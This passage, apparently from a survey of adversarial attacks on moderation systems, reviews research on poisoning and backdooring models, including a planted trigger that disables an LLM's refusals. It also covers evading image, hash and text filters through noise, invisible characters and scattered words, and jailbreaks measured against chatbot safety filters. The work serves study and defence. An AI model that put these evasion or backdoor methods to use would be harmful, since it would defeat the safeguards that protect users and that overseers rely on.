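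An attacker who poisons the training data can create his own shortcuts instead of relying on coincidences the data already contain. He could write 12 harmless posts containing a token he invented, then wait for the filter's owner to collect them and correctly label them as safe. After the next round of training, adding the token to any post multiplies the filter's odds of "safe" for that post by almost exactly 13.

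The attacker has chosen his perturbation before training, so he doesn't have to search for one afterwards or lose accounts to flagged queries. The weakness he plants is called a backdoor, and the token that activates it is the trigger. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because the filter behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. But the attacker has to get his examples into the data and then wait, without knowing whether they survived the owner's checks.

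An attacker can also poison training data to make a model unreliable as a whole. Siva Kumar and colleagues call this indiscriminate poisoning and distinguish it from targeted poisoning, which makes a model misjudge particular examples. They cite an experiment on a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. False records making up 8% of the training data changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

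The catalogue lists backdoors separately, as something a dishonest supplier builds into a model in breach of access rules. An attacker can also plant a backdoor through public data, without breaking into anything.

### Spammers and the "not spam" button

Gmail's spam filter learns from users' reports that a message is "not spam". Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of their own messages this way to shift the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail, according to Bursztein (2018) in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on his work on Google's defences. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether any of them worked.

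This method works like the mislabelled insult. If 12 messages containing a spammer's favourite phrase would normally count as spam, and his accounts get all 12 relabelled as legitimate, the odds that the phrase indicates spam fall by a factor of 169. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any user or small group can contribute to the training data. The spammer then needs more accounts, much as bans make a query search use up more accounts. Bursztein also advises comparing each newly trained filter with the previous one, and releasing it only if it correctly judges a fixed set of trusted examples. This last check would catch a broad shift in the boundary but could easily miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the examples.

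A laboratory attack on SpamBayes, another spam filter that learns from its mail, had the opposite aim of making the filter block legitimate mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an adversary who controls 1% of the training messages can make the filter useless. They also demonstrated a targeted version that stops a victim from receiving particular messages. Users may well turn off a filter that blocks legitimate mail, which would also help spammers.

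### Buying a share of the training data

Most research on poisoning had assumed that the attacker could get his examples into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how he might do it. The makers of large image collections often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some website owners later let their domain names lapse. Anyone who buys one of these names can choose which pictures subsequent users download from it, while the captions stay the same.

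The researchers calculated that an attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed domains and controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Three older collections of celebrity faces were more exposed, with 3.7% to 6.5% of their images on lapsed domains. People were still downloading these collections several times a month. The researchers bought some of the domains to count the downloads but returned an error message instead of a picture, so they did not poison any data.

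To find out what an attacker could achieve, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches pictures to text. They had two goals:

- Making the model assign a chosen wrong label to a particular picture worked 60% of the time.
- Making the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion judge a particular picture unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

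The second result is a false block, which would help someone who wants to suppress an innocent picture. The researchers did not test the reverse, getting a forbidden picture through. They looked for signs that anyone had already used lapsed domains to poison LAION-400M or a smaller collection, and found none.

Text data had a similar weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but many text collections come from snapshots that the site takes on a regular schedule. Carlini's group could predict to within about half an hour when a snapshot would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it soon afterwards. Without making any edits, the group estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, but it expected limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

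The simplest defence for image collections is to publish a cryptographic hash of every picture, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Users can then discard any picture that doesn't match. Six of the collections now provide hashes, but checking them also discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode images. In one collection of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million still matched. Carlini and colleagues advise against using looser fingerprints that ignore small changes, because an attacker could use a perturbation attack to alter a poisoned picture until its fingerprint matched.

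### How many examples a backdoor needs

In the naive Bayes filter, the factor of 13 comes from the 12 posts alone. It would still be 13 with a million other posts of each kind instead of 10,000, as long as none of them contained the token. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would instead need a fixed share of a large language model's training data, which would make big models very hard to poison.

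Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added to each training set 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

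Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to someone trying to get past a filter. The researchers also did not test whether these backdoors would survive the further training models normally get before release. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues' results on fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a smaller set of examples, are more relevant to filters because many text filters are fine-tuned language models. The researchers planted a backdoor that switched off a model's refusal of harmful requests. Its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The model usually ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester would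 be unlikely to find the backdoor by chance. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that the feasibility of this is less studied than that of poisoning public web data.

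## How well do image filters hold up?

Someone may be able to get a forbidden picture past a filter without a search, a surrogate model or any knowledge of the filter's training data. In an audit from July 2026, Alecci and colleagues measured how often applying a standard image-editing effect changes the verdict of commercial moderation services. They sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch.

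The tests used seven image effects. Three are fixed: converting the picture to greyscale, inverting its colours like a photographic negative, and swapping its colour channels. The other four have adjustable strength: two kinds of blur, Gaussian noise (which shifts every pixel value by a random amount), and salt-and-pepper noise (which turns scattered pixels black or white). The tests did not use a service's answers to choose what to try next.

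### What counted as a success

To compare the services, the researchers drew 1,000 pictures at random from LSPD, a research collection of pornography. They sent every unaltered picture to each service and used its verdict as the baseline instead of the collection's own labels, because such labels often don't match a provider's rules. OpenAI flagged 912, Amazon 962 and Google 985. The attack success rates for each service count only the pictures it had flagged.

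Only OpenAI returns a plain yes or no. The researchers counted a picture as blocked by Amazon if the service returned any moderation label, and by Google if it rated at least one category "likely" or "very likely". So an altered picture passed Amazon only when every label had disappeared. A platform that acts on only some of the labels would be more lenient.

Enough noise or blur will get any picture past a filter by destroying it. To rule this out, the researchers limited the adjustable effects with the multi-scale structural similarity index, or MS-SSIM. It extends a simpler index, SSIM, which compares two image patches by

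SSIM = (2mm′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / [(m² + m′² + C₁)(v + v′ + C₂)].

m and m′ are the average brightness of the two patches, v and v′ are their variances (a measure of contrast), and c is their covariance, which is high when both patches are light and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are tiny constants that keep the denominator from getting too close to zero. The score is 1 when the patches are identical.

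Suppose someone adds random noise with a variance of 0.04 to a patch that has the same variance. The average brightness and the covariance with the original patch stay the same, but the patch's variance doubles to 0.08, so the SSIM score falls to about 0.08/0.12, or 0.67. MS-SSIM repeats the comparison several times, halving the resolution each time, and combines the results in a weighted product. Each halving averages four pixels into one, so the first cuts the variance of the noise to 0.01. If the patch keeps its own contrast, the score at that scale is 0.08/0.09, or 0.89. MS-SSIM therefore tolerates fine noise fairly well, and a picture that scores 0.6 can be visibly speckled. These changes are much cruder than the nearly invisible ones that a query search is meant to find.

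For each picture and each adjustable effect, the researchers used the strongest tested version that still met the similarity limit. They set no limit for the fixed effects. Colour inversion would have failed any limit because it reverses the sign of the covariance and can push the similarity score close to −1, even though people can usually still tell what the picture shows.

| Effect | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
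|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, similarity at least 0.6 | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

After colour inversion, Amazon passed 423 of the 962 pictures it had flagged, while Google passed 62 of 985. Amazon's failures are probably due more to the reversal of light and dark than to the change in skin tones, because greyscale removes all colour and hardly affected its classifications. Salt-and-pepper noise was a problem for all three services, and even the two more robust ones passed almost a third of the pornographic pictures they had previously blocked.

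OpenAI says omni-moderation is built on GPT-4o, a general model that handles both text and images. Omni-moderation did worse than Google's service on all three fixed effects and about as well on noise. Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing conventional classifiers with such models doesn't by itself make moderation robust. This conclusion is fair for omni-moderation, but the audit doesn't allow a direct comparison of old and new designs, because Amazon and Google don't disclose enough about their models.

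### Self-harm, violence and memes

Omni-moderation is free, so the researchers could test it on more pictures. They used 3,010 pictures covering sexual content, violence and self-harm from UnsafeBench, a collection for testing safety classifiers. They also used 11,605 pictures from Hateful Memes, in which the harm may depend on the combination of picture and caption.

| | LSPD | UnsafeBench | Hateful Memes |
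|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before any change | 91.2% | 23.4% | 11.5% |
| Then passed in greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Then passed with swapped channels | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |
| Then passed with inverted colours | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |

In UnsafeBench, verdicts on self-harm were the easiest to change, followed by those on sexual content. Verdicts on violence were the hardest to change at most similarity limits. The service originally flagged fewer than a quarter of the UnsafeBench pictures, so many of the flagged ones may have been close to its decision boundary, where a crude change is more likely to succeed. The pornography in LSPD probably contained more clear-cut cases.

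The meme results provide little evidence of how well omni-moderation recognises a hateful message, because it checks for hate and harassment only in text input and the researchers submitted each meme as an image. The 1,337 flagged memes presumably triggered the sexual, violence or self-harm categories.

In another test on LSPD, the researchers dropped the similarity limit and looked for the weakest setting that got each flagged picture past OpenAI's filter. Every picture passed at some level of Gaussian noise, 99.56% passed with salt-and-pepper noise, and 86% to 89% passed with blur. For both kinds of noise, the median picture needed about 40% of the maximum strength tested. Some of these pictures may have been too damaged for anyone to want to post.

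The audit tested moderation services rather than whole platforms. A platform may also consider the account's history, run several filters in layers or send doubtful pictures to a person, and the audit doesn't show how many altered pictures would get past these checks. An optimised attack, which uses the service's answers to choose its changes, should need smaller changes than blindly added noise, but its success rate against these three services is unknown.

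### The same kind of noise in 2017

Google's service already had trouble with noise nine years earlier. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) added salt-and-pepper noise to 100 ImageNet photographs in steps of 5% until none of the returned labels were related to the original image. On average this meant replacing 14.25% of the pixel values, and 35% was always enough. In 40 portraits, the service stopped finding the face when an average of 23.8% of the pixel values had been replaced.

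Random noise works here because it changes the picture so much. In a standard 224-by-224 picture whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, replacing 14.25% of the values at random produces a change with an L2 size of about 85, roughly 14 times that of moving every value by 4/255. An attacker who doesn't know which direction to move the values in can make a larger change instead, as long as people can still make out the picture.

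Hosseini and colleagues warned that noise could get inappropriate pictures past a filter, but they tested Google's labels, face detection and text recognition rather than its explicit-content detector. Comparing their results with those of the 2026 audit therefore can't show whether Google's moderation has improved. When they ran the noisy pictures through a standard noise-removal filter before sending them, the service returned mostly the same answers as for the originals. A moderation service could easily do the same, although an attacker who knew about the noise-removal filter could switch to a change that it doesn't remove.

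### Matching against known pictures

A platform can also check whether an upload is a copy of a picture on a list of banned images. It does this with a perceptual hash, a short code that changes only slightly when the picture does, because a cryptographic hash would miss resized or recompressed copies.

One of the simplest perceptual hashes, aHash, shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey pixels and produces a 64-bit code by writing a 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and a 0 for each other pixel. The system counts the bits that differ between two codes and reports a match if the count is at most a threshold T. With T = 5, a resized copy that differs in 3 bits matches, while a picture that differs in 30 doesn't.

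An attacker can aim for two opposite errors. In evasion, he alters a listed picture until its hash is more than T bits from the original's. In a forced collision, he alters a harmless picture until its hash matches one on the list. Such pictures could overwhelm the reviewers or incriminate whoever receives them.

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested evasion on five hashing methods, including aHash and Meta's PDQ. They assumed that the attacker could hash any picture, any number of times. Their attack used NES, the gradient estimate described earlier, with the distance between hashes in place of a classifier's score. For each method, they attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures in each of ten trials, at three thresholds. The attack failed on only one picture, which was hashed with aHash.

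At the highest thresholds, a root-mean-square change of up to 0.10 per pixel was enough to get 73.4% of pictures past PDQ and higher shares past the other methods. Jain and colleagues call such changes imperceptible, although 0.10 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps.

A defender can raise the threshold T to catch more altered copies, but then unrelated pictures start to match. Jain and colleagues estimated how many false matches would result from checking the 4.5 billion pictures that WhatsApp users shared daily in 2017 against a list of 100,000 pictures. For PDQ, whose hashes have 256 bits, they estimated about 1 million false matches a day at T = 70, 130 million at T = 85 and 1.6 billion at T = 90. Adding the hashes of altered copies to the list wouldn't help much either, because repeated attacks on one picture gave hashes about as far from one another as the threshold.

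Keeping the hashing on a server makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices, a change to an image that defeats one perceptual hash is likely to defeat many others, so an attacker can develop the change and test it against a hashing method he has access to.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check pictures for known child sexual abuse material as users uploaded them to iCloud. The user's device would compute a perceptual hash called NeuralHash. A neural network turns each picture into 128 numbers, the coordinates of a point in 128-dimensional space. Ninety-six fixed planes divide that space, and each of the hash's 96 bits records which side of one plane the point is on. If a picture's point is close to a plane, a slight shift across it is enough to flip that bit.

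Anyone could extract the network because it was on the device, as Skyld later did with the SafetyCore filter on Android. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac and used its gradients to attack 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They changed at least one bit of the hash for every picture, in about five steps on average. The largest change to any pixel value averaged about half a brightness step, so saving the picture in an ordinary format might undo some of these attacks. But they could also flip more than half of the hash bits for every picture, with an average SSIM of 0.96 to the original, and a tolerant threshold would not catch those changes.

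Some ordinary edits also changed the hash. Rotating a picture by one degree changed more than 5% of the bits on average, and rotating it by 32 degrees changed more than 30%. Moderate compression changed only about 2%.

To test forced collisions, the researchers used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for Apple's list. They tried to change other pictures so that each matched the nearest of these hashes, and succeeded 90.81% of the time. The changed pictures had an average SSIM of 0.96, but some had conspicuous patches of colour.

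Apple (2021) defended the design in a review of possible threats. In a test on 100 million photographs that contained no abuse material, NeuralHash produced three false matches. Apple assumed a much higher false-match rate of one in a million and planned to act only when an account had about 30 matches, so that the probability of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. Human reviewers would look at reduced versions of the matching pictures before Apple reported anyone.

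At that assumed rate, a library of 100,000 photographs would produce 0.1 false matches on average, and if they occurred independently, 30 in one library would be almost impossible. This calculation covers accidental matches but not an attacker who sends someone 30 forged pictures. Apple's defense against forgery was to keep the list secret and check every match with a second, independent perceptual hash before human review. The blog Educated Guesswork notes that anyone who knows of a picture on the list can compute its NeuralHash, so secrecy gives only partial protection. A forger would still have to get past the second hash and the reviewers, but none of these safeguards deals with evasion.

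Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper for a 2026 security conference, that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices for an undisclosed purpose. They looked for pairs of unaltered, visibly different pictures with the same NeuralHash. If the hash's 96 bits were independent and random, the first such pair should appear after about 2^48 (281 trillion) pictures. They found several after 2^16 (65,536) photographs of faces.

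Finding any two pictures that collide in a large set is much easier than finding one that matches a particular list, so this doesn't refute Apple's figure of three in 100 million. But 65,536 pictures form about 2.1 billion pairs. If one of those pairs collides, a portrait checked against a million similar portraits has about one chance in 2,100 of a false match, far worse than the one in a million Apple assumed. The error rate evidently depends on what the pictures show, and someone who takes thousands of portraits could get false matches that aren't independent. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was investigating solutions.

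Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which more than 150 organisations use to find abuse material. They found unaltered, visibly different pictures with nearly identical hashes after about 25,000 to 131,000 evaluations, depending on the threshold. The European Commission has cited a false-positive rate for PhotoDNA of no more than one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that figure to a 2019 report by PhotoDNA's creator, which doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

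### Multimodal models as moderators

Hash matching finds only known pictures, so platforms increasingly use multimodal language models, which take both images and text, to judge new ones. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Making MLLMs Blind*, tested six such models on 1,700 pictures with harmful messages in forms that people can read but models tend to miss or misunderstand. They kept a picture only if at least two of three people could read the message.

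GPT-5 judged 98.6% of the pictures safe and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5%. Four versions of the open model Qwen3-VL ranged from 87.7% to 91.9%, and the largest did hardly better than the smallest. GPT-5 transcribed the message in only 21.6% of the pictures, but models often judged a picture safe even when they could read its message. In a group of pictures where the text was legible but the context made it look harmless, Gemini transcribed 64.2% of the messages and still judged 83.7% of the pictures safe.

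These rates are not comparable with those in the commercial audit, which counted only pictures that a service had first blocked. Li and colleagues had no undisguised versions of the messages to test, so some of the failures they recorded may involve messages that the model would have allowed even without the disguise.

*Xuanwu* (2026), which describes a multimodal model built for industrial content moderation, reports that general-purpose models miss more violations when text is tiny or pictures are heavily distorted. It attributes this to their training mainly on natural images and public data sets, which contain few examples of deliberate disguise.

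Li and colleagues tried two defences. Instructing the largest Qwen3-VL model to examine each picture step by step lowered the share of disguised pictures judged safe from 90.4% to 83.2%, but raised false alarms on harmless pictures from 1.5% to 4.2%. Fine-tuning a smaller, older Qwen model on half of the disguised pictures lowered the share judged safe in the other half from 95.0% to 13.5%. But the share of messages it could transcribe rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%, so the researchers suspect that it mainly learned what disguised pictures look like. It might do much worse on a new kind of disguise. Its false alarms also rose from 1.6% to 8.2%, which on a platform with a million harmless uploads a day would mean 82,000 wrongly blocked pictures instead of 16,000.

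## How well do text filters hold up?

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as he can a pixel's brightness. A text filter turns words into lists of numbers, and he could calculate a slight shift in those numbers, but the result would usually match no word he can type. He has to add, delete or replace whole characters or words, and a single new word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A text attack must therefore keep the message understandable to a reader, instead of staying within an L-infinity or L2 limit. Researchers check this by counting edits, comparing the original and altered text with a language model, or asking people.

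### Searching without small steps

If the filter returns a score, the attacker can first find which words matter most. Suppose a toxicity filter gives the comment "that referee is a useless idiot" a score of 0.92. The attacker deletes one word at a time and finds that the score falls to 0.40 without "idiot" and to 0.81 without "useless", while deleting any of the other four words barely changes it. He then restores the comment, tries ten replacements for "idiot", keeps the one with the lowest score, and does the same for "useless" if he needs to. This takes at most 27 queries, including the first. Testing every combination, with each of the six words either kept or swapped for one of ten replacements, would take about 1.8 million.

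An attacker can replace words with synonyms, or with misspellings or look-alike characters that leave the word recognisable, or can rewrite the whole sentence. If the filter returns only a verdict, the attacker learns nothing from deleting single words until the verdict changes. But he can start from a heavily altered version that passes and restore the original words one by one, as long as the text still passes.

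### Misspelled insults

Perspective, a service from Google and its Jigsaw unit, scores the toxicity of comments for publishers and online communities. In February 2017, soon after its demonstration website opened, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered nine of the site's sample comments by repeating or swapping letters, or separating them with dots or spaces. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) reports that the toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%.

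The naive Bayes filter described earlier shows why this can work. A common insult sharply lowers the odds of "safe", but a misspelling the filter has never seen leaves them unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues also found that an altered insult that worked in one comment was likely to work in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary and skip most of the search. The filter they tested also raised false alarms when they negated the insults, for example by writing that someone was "not" an idiot. The scores stayed between 65% and 84%.

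In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested seven hate-speech models with three kinds of automatic change: altering words, adding or removing the spaces between them, and appending harmless words. Every model was vulnerable. A combination of two changes completely broke the word-based models and considerably weakened Perspective and the character-based models. The character-based models held up better because a misspelled word still shares most of its letter sequences with the original. Training on altered examples helped but didn't fully stop the attacks.

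These models also had trouble with unaltered text from unfamiliar sources. On the kind of data used to train them, the six two-class models scored 0.70 to 0.86 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. On other collections of hateful posts, the scores fell to between 0.11 and 0.51. Someone whose abuse doesn't resemble the training examples may therefore get past such a filter without trying to evade it.

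Perspective has changed since then, but researchers have continued to find faults. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, reported serious shortcomings after a major update in 2022, and *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement since the 2017 attack. Jigsaw will close the service after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss the effect on research in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, since many studies used Perspective to measure toxicity.

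### Changes that readers can't see

Text can also be perturbed almost invisibly. Computers store each character as a number, and different numbers can produce the same shape on the screen, as with the Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Other characters have no width, or serve only to change the direction of the text or delete what came before.

According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), Boucher and colleagues used foreign and invisible characters in 2021 to make sentences that looked the same as the originals but fooled text classifiers. The characters disrupt the step before classification, in which the system splits the text into tokens. A word containing one becomes an unknown token or a series of meaningless fragments. To choose where to put the characters, the attack combines and varies a set of candidate texts and keeps those with the lowest score for the correct label, up to a fixed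 number of changes. When *Fact-Saboteurs* applied this to claims in a fact-checking system, the search often hid names and main verbs.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, tested whether invisible and look-alike characters survive delivery by sending altered messages over ordinary SMS and its successor, RCS. The characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. *Fall of Giants* (2021) cites a 2018 phishing campaign that put zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's checks.

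### Rewriting the whole sentence

Character and word attacks seem to work less well on systems built around large language models. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, tested four of the older methods on misinformation detectors that look up evidence for a claim and then judge it true or false. Against three modern detectors, none succeeded on more than 3.90% of claims.

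Their own attack uses two copies of GPT-4o. The first rewrites the claim. Automatic checks test whether the rewrite keeps the meaning and reads naturally, and the detector labels it "true" or "false". If the attempt fails, the second copy uses the earlier attempts to revise the first one's instructions. The attack stops after ten queries. The researchers tested it on 500 political claims, trying to make false claims pass as true and true ones as false.

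| Detector | Full attack | Instructions never revised | Full attack, simplified text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 14.55% | 10.43% |
| ICL | 30.35% | 20.11% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 35.92% | 20.77% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 95.02% | 58.28% |

Most of the successes came from rewriting alone, and revising the instructions added 2 to 10 percentage points to the success rate. An attack on one claim cost $0.30 to $0.50. ClaimBuster, the oldest of the four, looks for evidence by matching words, so almost any rewrite defeated it. The researchers also counted its answer "not enough info" as a mistake, which means many of these successes left the claim unverified rather than accepted.

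The older methods need scores, which the detectors don't return, so they had to search on a surrogate model. The new attack could query its target, and Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unequal. Even the version of the new attack that never revised its instructions could submit new rewrites until one worked, so its results don't fully separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of querying the target.

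The rewrites may also have changed the meaning of the claims. The successful ones used more words such as "might", "some" and "reportedly". A false claim that a minister took a bribe can become true when it is rewritten to say that he reportedly might have taken one, and a detector that then labels it true is correct. One of the checks should have rejected such changes, but it relied on GPT-4o, which had also written the text. Three people judged 200 pairs of claims to help set the limits for the other similarity checks, but nobody evaluated whether the successful rewrites kept their meaning.

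Successful rewrites were also longer and harder to read than the originals, so the researchers had a language model simplify each text before passing it to the detector. This reduced the attack's success rate against the three modern detectors by 48% to 65% (last column of the table). A real service might get smaller reductions, because an attacker who queried the defended system from the start could look for rewrites that still fool the detector after simplification.

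### Words that stand out to people

Most attacks try to keep the reader from noticing the change, but Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, made it easy to notice. They scattered the words of a harmful message through a harmless text, such as a favourable hotel review, and used layout and emphasis to make those words stand out. A person sees the harmful message at a glance, while a moderation system that processes the characters in order finds mostly harmless text.

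The researchers first tested which designs people could read. They combined six placements, three ways of dividing the words and six visual styles into 108 designs. In a first survey, 120 people compared pairs of designs, and the researchers kept the best 21. A second survey asked 250 people to type out any harmful words they found. Ten designs had recognition rates of at least 80%, and the attack used only these.

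Ten moderation systems detected 0% to 17% of harmful messages submitted once in the most recognisable design, which 92% of participants could read, compared with 45% to 100% of the same kinds of message in plain form. The rates varied by system and type of harm. The current version of the paper covers thirteen systems, including commercial services and open models. It reports that, with up to three queries per message, people recognised more than 86% of the messages, while the systems detected fewer than 1%. An attacker who needs so few attempts would also have hardly any queries flagged.

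Scattering the words was enough on its own to get about 70% of messages past Perspective, and the best design raised this to 99%. Plain characters carry no colour or highlighting, so the increase may come from formatting codes or from the exact placement of the words. The attack also worked with harmful messages of up to twenty words, twice the limit in the main test.

The recognition rates probably overstate what an ordinary reader would notice, because the participants knew they were looking for harmful content. They weren't simply guessing, though, since people reported harmful content in only about 3% of cases in two control surveys with only harmless texts.

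Yang and colleagues also ran three older attacks that change characters or words. Between 5% and 63% of the altered messages got through, depending on the system. These figures include messages that the systems would have missed without any change, so they are not attack success rates in the sense used for images. Perspective missed about 32% of the altered messages, but it had already missed 6% to 38% of the unaltered ones, depending on the type of harm. GPT-4o missed 8% to 10% of the altered messages and 0% to 11% of the unaltered ones. The older attacks therefore seem to have had little effect on these two systems, which is consistent with the attacks' poor results against the modern misinformation detectors.

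### Filters around language models

Companies also protect chatbots with text filters, one that checks the user's request and another that checks the model's reply. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model's safety training would normally prevent. Most jailbreak research tests the model alone, although a harmful exchange in a real product may also have to get past both filters.

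Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, tested six filters against ten jailbreak methods applied to 417 harmful requests in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They counted a jailbreak as passed only if neither the prompt nor the reply was flagged. At least one filter could detect nearly every method, so earlier studies that left out filters may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. A 2026 conference version of the paper keeps this conclusion.

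A filter that blocks everything would catch every jailbreak, so the researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. They then measured how often the filters flagged undisguised requests of each kind.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
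| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard caught almost every jailbreak, but it also flagged all of the harmless requests, so its detections aren't evidence of robustness. The conclusion is based mainly on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter. It let through fewer than 5% of jailbreaks in most tests, but each check took about seven seconds and cost almost one cent. Llama Guard was far faster and raised fewer false alarms, but some jailbreak methods got more than a quarter of their prompts past it.

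Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the rates in the table, Llama Guard would catch 960 of them and wrongly flag about 60,000 harmless ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the harmless requests in the test were deliberately harder than most users' requests. They included a poem about the Holocaust and questions about the history of bomb technology.

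The jailbreaks were also at a disadvantage because their designers had mostly aimed them at the language model rather than the filters, so the test was closer to checking for known attacks than to an adaptive attack. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, searched against the filters themselves and evaded OpenAI's safety classifier and Llama Guard nearly 100% of the time. Newer filters and models have since replaced those in both studies, so the exact rates may no longer hold, but the gap between them shows how much an attack's success depends on whether the attacker takes the filter into account.

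### Cleaning the text first

A service can remove many character-level tricks by normalising the text, which means converting different versions of a character to one standard form, before filtering it. It can delete invisible characters, replace look-alikes with ordinary letters and correct spelling. These steps take little computation and don't require retraining the filter.

Deleting invisible characters also removes some that people need. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that direction characters support languages written from right to left, and that one of the invisible characters keeps neighbouring letters from joining. Persian spelling uses that character routinely. Deleting the character everywhere could change how words look and confuse a filter trained on correctly written Persian.

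Replacing look-alikes is riskier still. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") looks the same as the English word "cop". A service that converts every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter would read the Russian word as the English one, and would leave many longer Russian words in a mix of alphabets. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding characters, publishes lists of look-alikes, but a service can't use a list alone to distinguish a disguised word from ordinary Russian. A more careful rule would replace a letter only when the rest of the word is in another alphabet, although some brand names and slang also mix alphabets. Spelling correction has similar problems with names, dialects and people writing in a second language, and Hosseini and colleagues warned that it could increase false alarms.

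A service can limit the damage by normalising only the copy it gives the filter and publishing the text as the user wrote it. It could also score both versions and act on the higher score, which would protect against a bad conversion that hides an insult but would combine the false alarms from both versions. If each version causes the filter to wrongly flag 2% of harmless posts, and the mistakes don't overlap, the service would block 4% of harmless posts.

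Another approach is to process text as people see it. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that replacing characters with look-alikes greatly reduced the accuracy of language systems but had little or no effect on human readers. One of its three remedies represents each character by its appearance, so that look-alikes get similar numbers. A service could also turn the whole post into an image and have a model read it. Invisible characters then disappear without a special rule, and Persian and Russian text stays unchanged. But the service would need a model that reads every script equally well, or the errors would shift to users of less common scripts.

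Turning text into a picture wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of scattered words either. In the test of multimodal models described earlier, GPT-5 failed to read most of the disguised messages. Normalisation doesn't help much because the words themselves are ordinary. Yang and colleagues note that a service could strip out colour and other formatting, but an attacker could still use capital letters, and people recognised about 80% of messages in one such design. The researchers recommend training filters on examples of these layouts, which requires access to the model's parameters. They found that instructing a model to watch for the layouts didn't generalise well.

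## How well do face detection and face recognition hold up?

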